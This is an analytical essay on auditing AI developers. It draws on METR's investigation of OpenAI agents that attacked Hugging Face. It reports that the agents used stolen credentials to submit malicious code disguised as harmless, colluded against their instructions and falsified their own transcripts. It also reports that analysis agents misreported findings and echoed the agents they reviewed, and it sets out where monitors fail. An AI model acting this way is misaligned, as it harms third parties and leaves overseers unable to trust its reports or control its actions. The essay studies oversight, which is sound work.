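AI-assisted review is the main proposal for closing the gap, and METR's team already relied on it. The team gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of other agents. METR says that without the agents, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available, but that they had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers.

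One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while making an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR took some time to catch some of the agents' mistakes, and it expects that others remain.

One analysis agent made a subtler error when summarising an incident in which another agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code, with a harmless-looking description, to a private Hugging Face repository. The summary did not make clear that this behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A summary written from that point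 of view can mislead the investigator even if every detail is accurate.

METR's measurements suggest that the analysis agents' reliability depended on the kind of question.

| Task | Result | What METR could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 100 random messages to their authors | Exact action found for 93, and a likely author for six more | A match between two sets of records |
| Find agents that considered alerting a person | Ten reported, of which only three to six were real | The ten reports, but not any cases the search had missed |
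| Find transcripts with falsified entries | At least 96 | Several further cases that the search had missed |
| Estimate how many agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts | At least 20% with a narrow definition, about 50% with looser ones | Mainly how much the answer depended on the definition |

These results come from one investigation with one model, and METR designed the searches in a hurry, so they are not a proper benchmark. The pattern is still plausible. Tracing a message has a definite answer, which the agent can confirm by finding the matching action. Judging whether an agent was interested in tampering requires interpreting ambiguous reasoning, and a small change in the instructions can more than double the count.

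Another problem was that the investigators were using one of the models under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol had run some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but METR is not confident that it would have detected a lie. METR also worried that reading about agents that worked together against their instructions might make the model more likely to do the same.

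Using OpenAI's own model also gave the company some control over the investigation. OpenAI's safety filters at first interfered with the analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking, and METR says that OpenAI's decision to switch them off was crucial. A less cooperative developer could obstruct a review by leaving its usual restrictions in place.

An auditor could avoid both problems by using a model from another company. The developer would reasonably object to sending its transcripts to a competitor, but the auditor could run a model with publicly available weights on the developer's own machines. A secure enclave like the one described earlier might also let a rival's model do the work without either company seeing the other's secrets. The publicly available model might be less capable than the developer's, so the auditor could use both and have people examine the cases where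 the two disagree.

### Whether automation closes the gap

The optimistic argument is that machine review can grow as fast as the work being reviewed, since both depend mainly on computing power. In the growth model above, auditors would keep up if better tools made the amount each person could review double every six months. That is fast, but the limit on tokens in the Hugging Face investigation rose tenfold in less than three weeks once OpenAI agreed to the increase. OpenAI's monitor already reads almost all of its internal coding agents' sessions within 30 minutes after they end, so a developer can evidently have a model read nearly everything.

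The tools should also improve. METR got somewhat better results by changing its instructions to the analysis agents, and later models will probably make fewer mistakes. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running very large numbers of evaluations, so a new auditor would not have to build everything from scratch.

But people still have to check the machines' conclusions, and they cannot do that any faster than before. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation produced well over a thousand pages of reports in six days. METR found the reports hard to understand and said they often failed to highlight the most important findings. In practice, the investigators had to accept much of the agents' analysis.

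Negative findings are the hardest to check. Suppose an AI reviewer reports no problems in a million transcripts, and an auditor wants 95% confidence that the reviewer is wrong about fewer than 1% of them. People would have to read about 300 of the transcripts and find no problems. At 19 working days per transcript, that would take one person 25 years.

A second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of violations will together miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but still 10% if they miss the same ones. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on similar data, may well miss the same violations. The agents under review may also get better at hiding violations, and those in the Hugging Face attack had already begun to falsify entries in their own transcripts.

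An auditor could test the reviewer with less human reading by planting known violations among the real transcripts and counting how many the reviewer finds. If it finds all of 59 planted cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of violations like those. The auditor can repeat the test with every new model. However, planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, especially real ones of a kind that nobody has thought of. In November 2025 METR said that it hoped to establish how the effectiveness of automated monitors changes with scale. Such results could help an auditor judge how capable a reviewer needs to be, though they too may not apply to unfamiliar behaviour.

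The pessimistic argument seems stronger at present for questions of motive and judgement, and the optimistic one for questions whose answers a person can confirm quickly. Auditors can therefore require an analysis agent to quote the exact passage behind each claim, so that a person can check a positive finding in minutes, even when the transcript is millions of tokens long. But this does not help with violations that the agent failed to report, so auditors should be most cautious about a report of no violations.

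### Slowing the work or auditing less of it

If auditing capacity cannot grow fast enough, developers could slow down. ETV Bharat reports that Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down and let safety measures catch up. In the growth model, if the work doubled every eight months instead of every four, the gap after two years would be twofold instead of sixteenfold. If the work still doubled every four months but stopped growing for a single six-month pause while auditing capacity kept expanding, the gap would be just under sixfold.

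Even a modest slowdown would help auditors a great deal, but only if it slowed the growth in the work they have to review. A company could delay its next model but run ten times as many copies of the current one, which would give auditors more transcripts to read. A pause would also help little if auditors lacked the money or access to expand during it.

A slowdown is doubtful. METR found that Anthropic was moving faster in the same months that its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. According to CNBC, President Trump has signalled that he will leave the companies alone. A developer that slows down alone also risks losing its lead to one with weaker safeguards.

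Auditors can more easily narrow the scope. OpenAI's November agreements do this by giving each assessor a limited subject. But even a narrow claim can require a lot of evidence to check. Apollo, for example, will assess four claims, quoted by thezvi, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One clear counterexample would refute that claim, but to support it, six people with four months would need evidence about nearly everything the models did inside the company. They would have to rely heavily on OpenAI's monitors or on their own AI reviewers.

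Auditors can also narrow an audit by concentrating on the agents that could do the most damage, such as those with access to model weights or to the code that trains the next model. This is sensible, but it would probably have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which on paper were among OpenAI's least dangerous. The company had meant to isolate them, and they started the message board with only the permissions they needed to install software.

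Axios reports that some evaluators instead want to widen the scope of outside testing to include models still in training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm. Testing during training would give auditors many more versions of each model to examine. They could make room for this by shifting resources from repeated tests of finished products, which the developer and its customers will also test, to internal work that nobody else outside the company can see.
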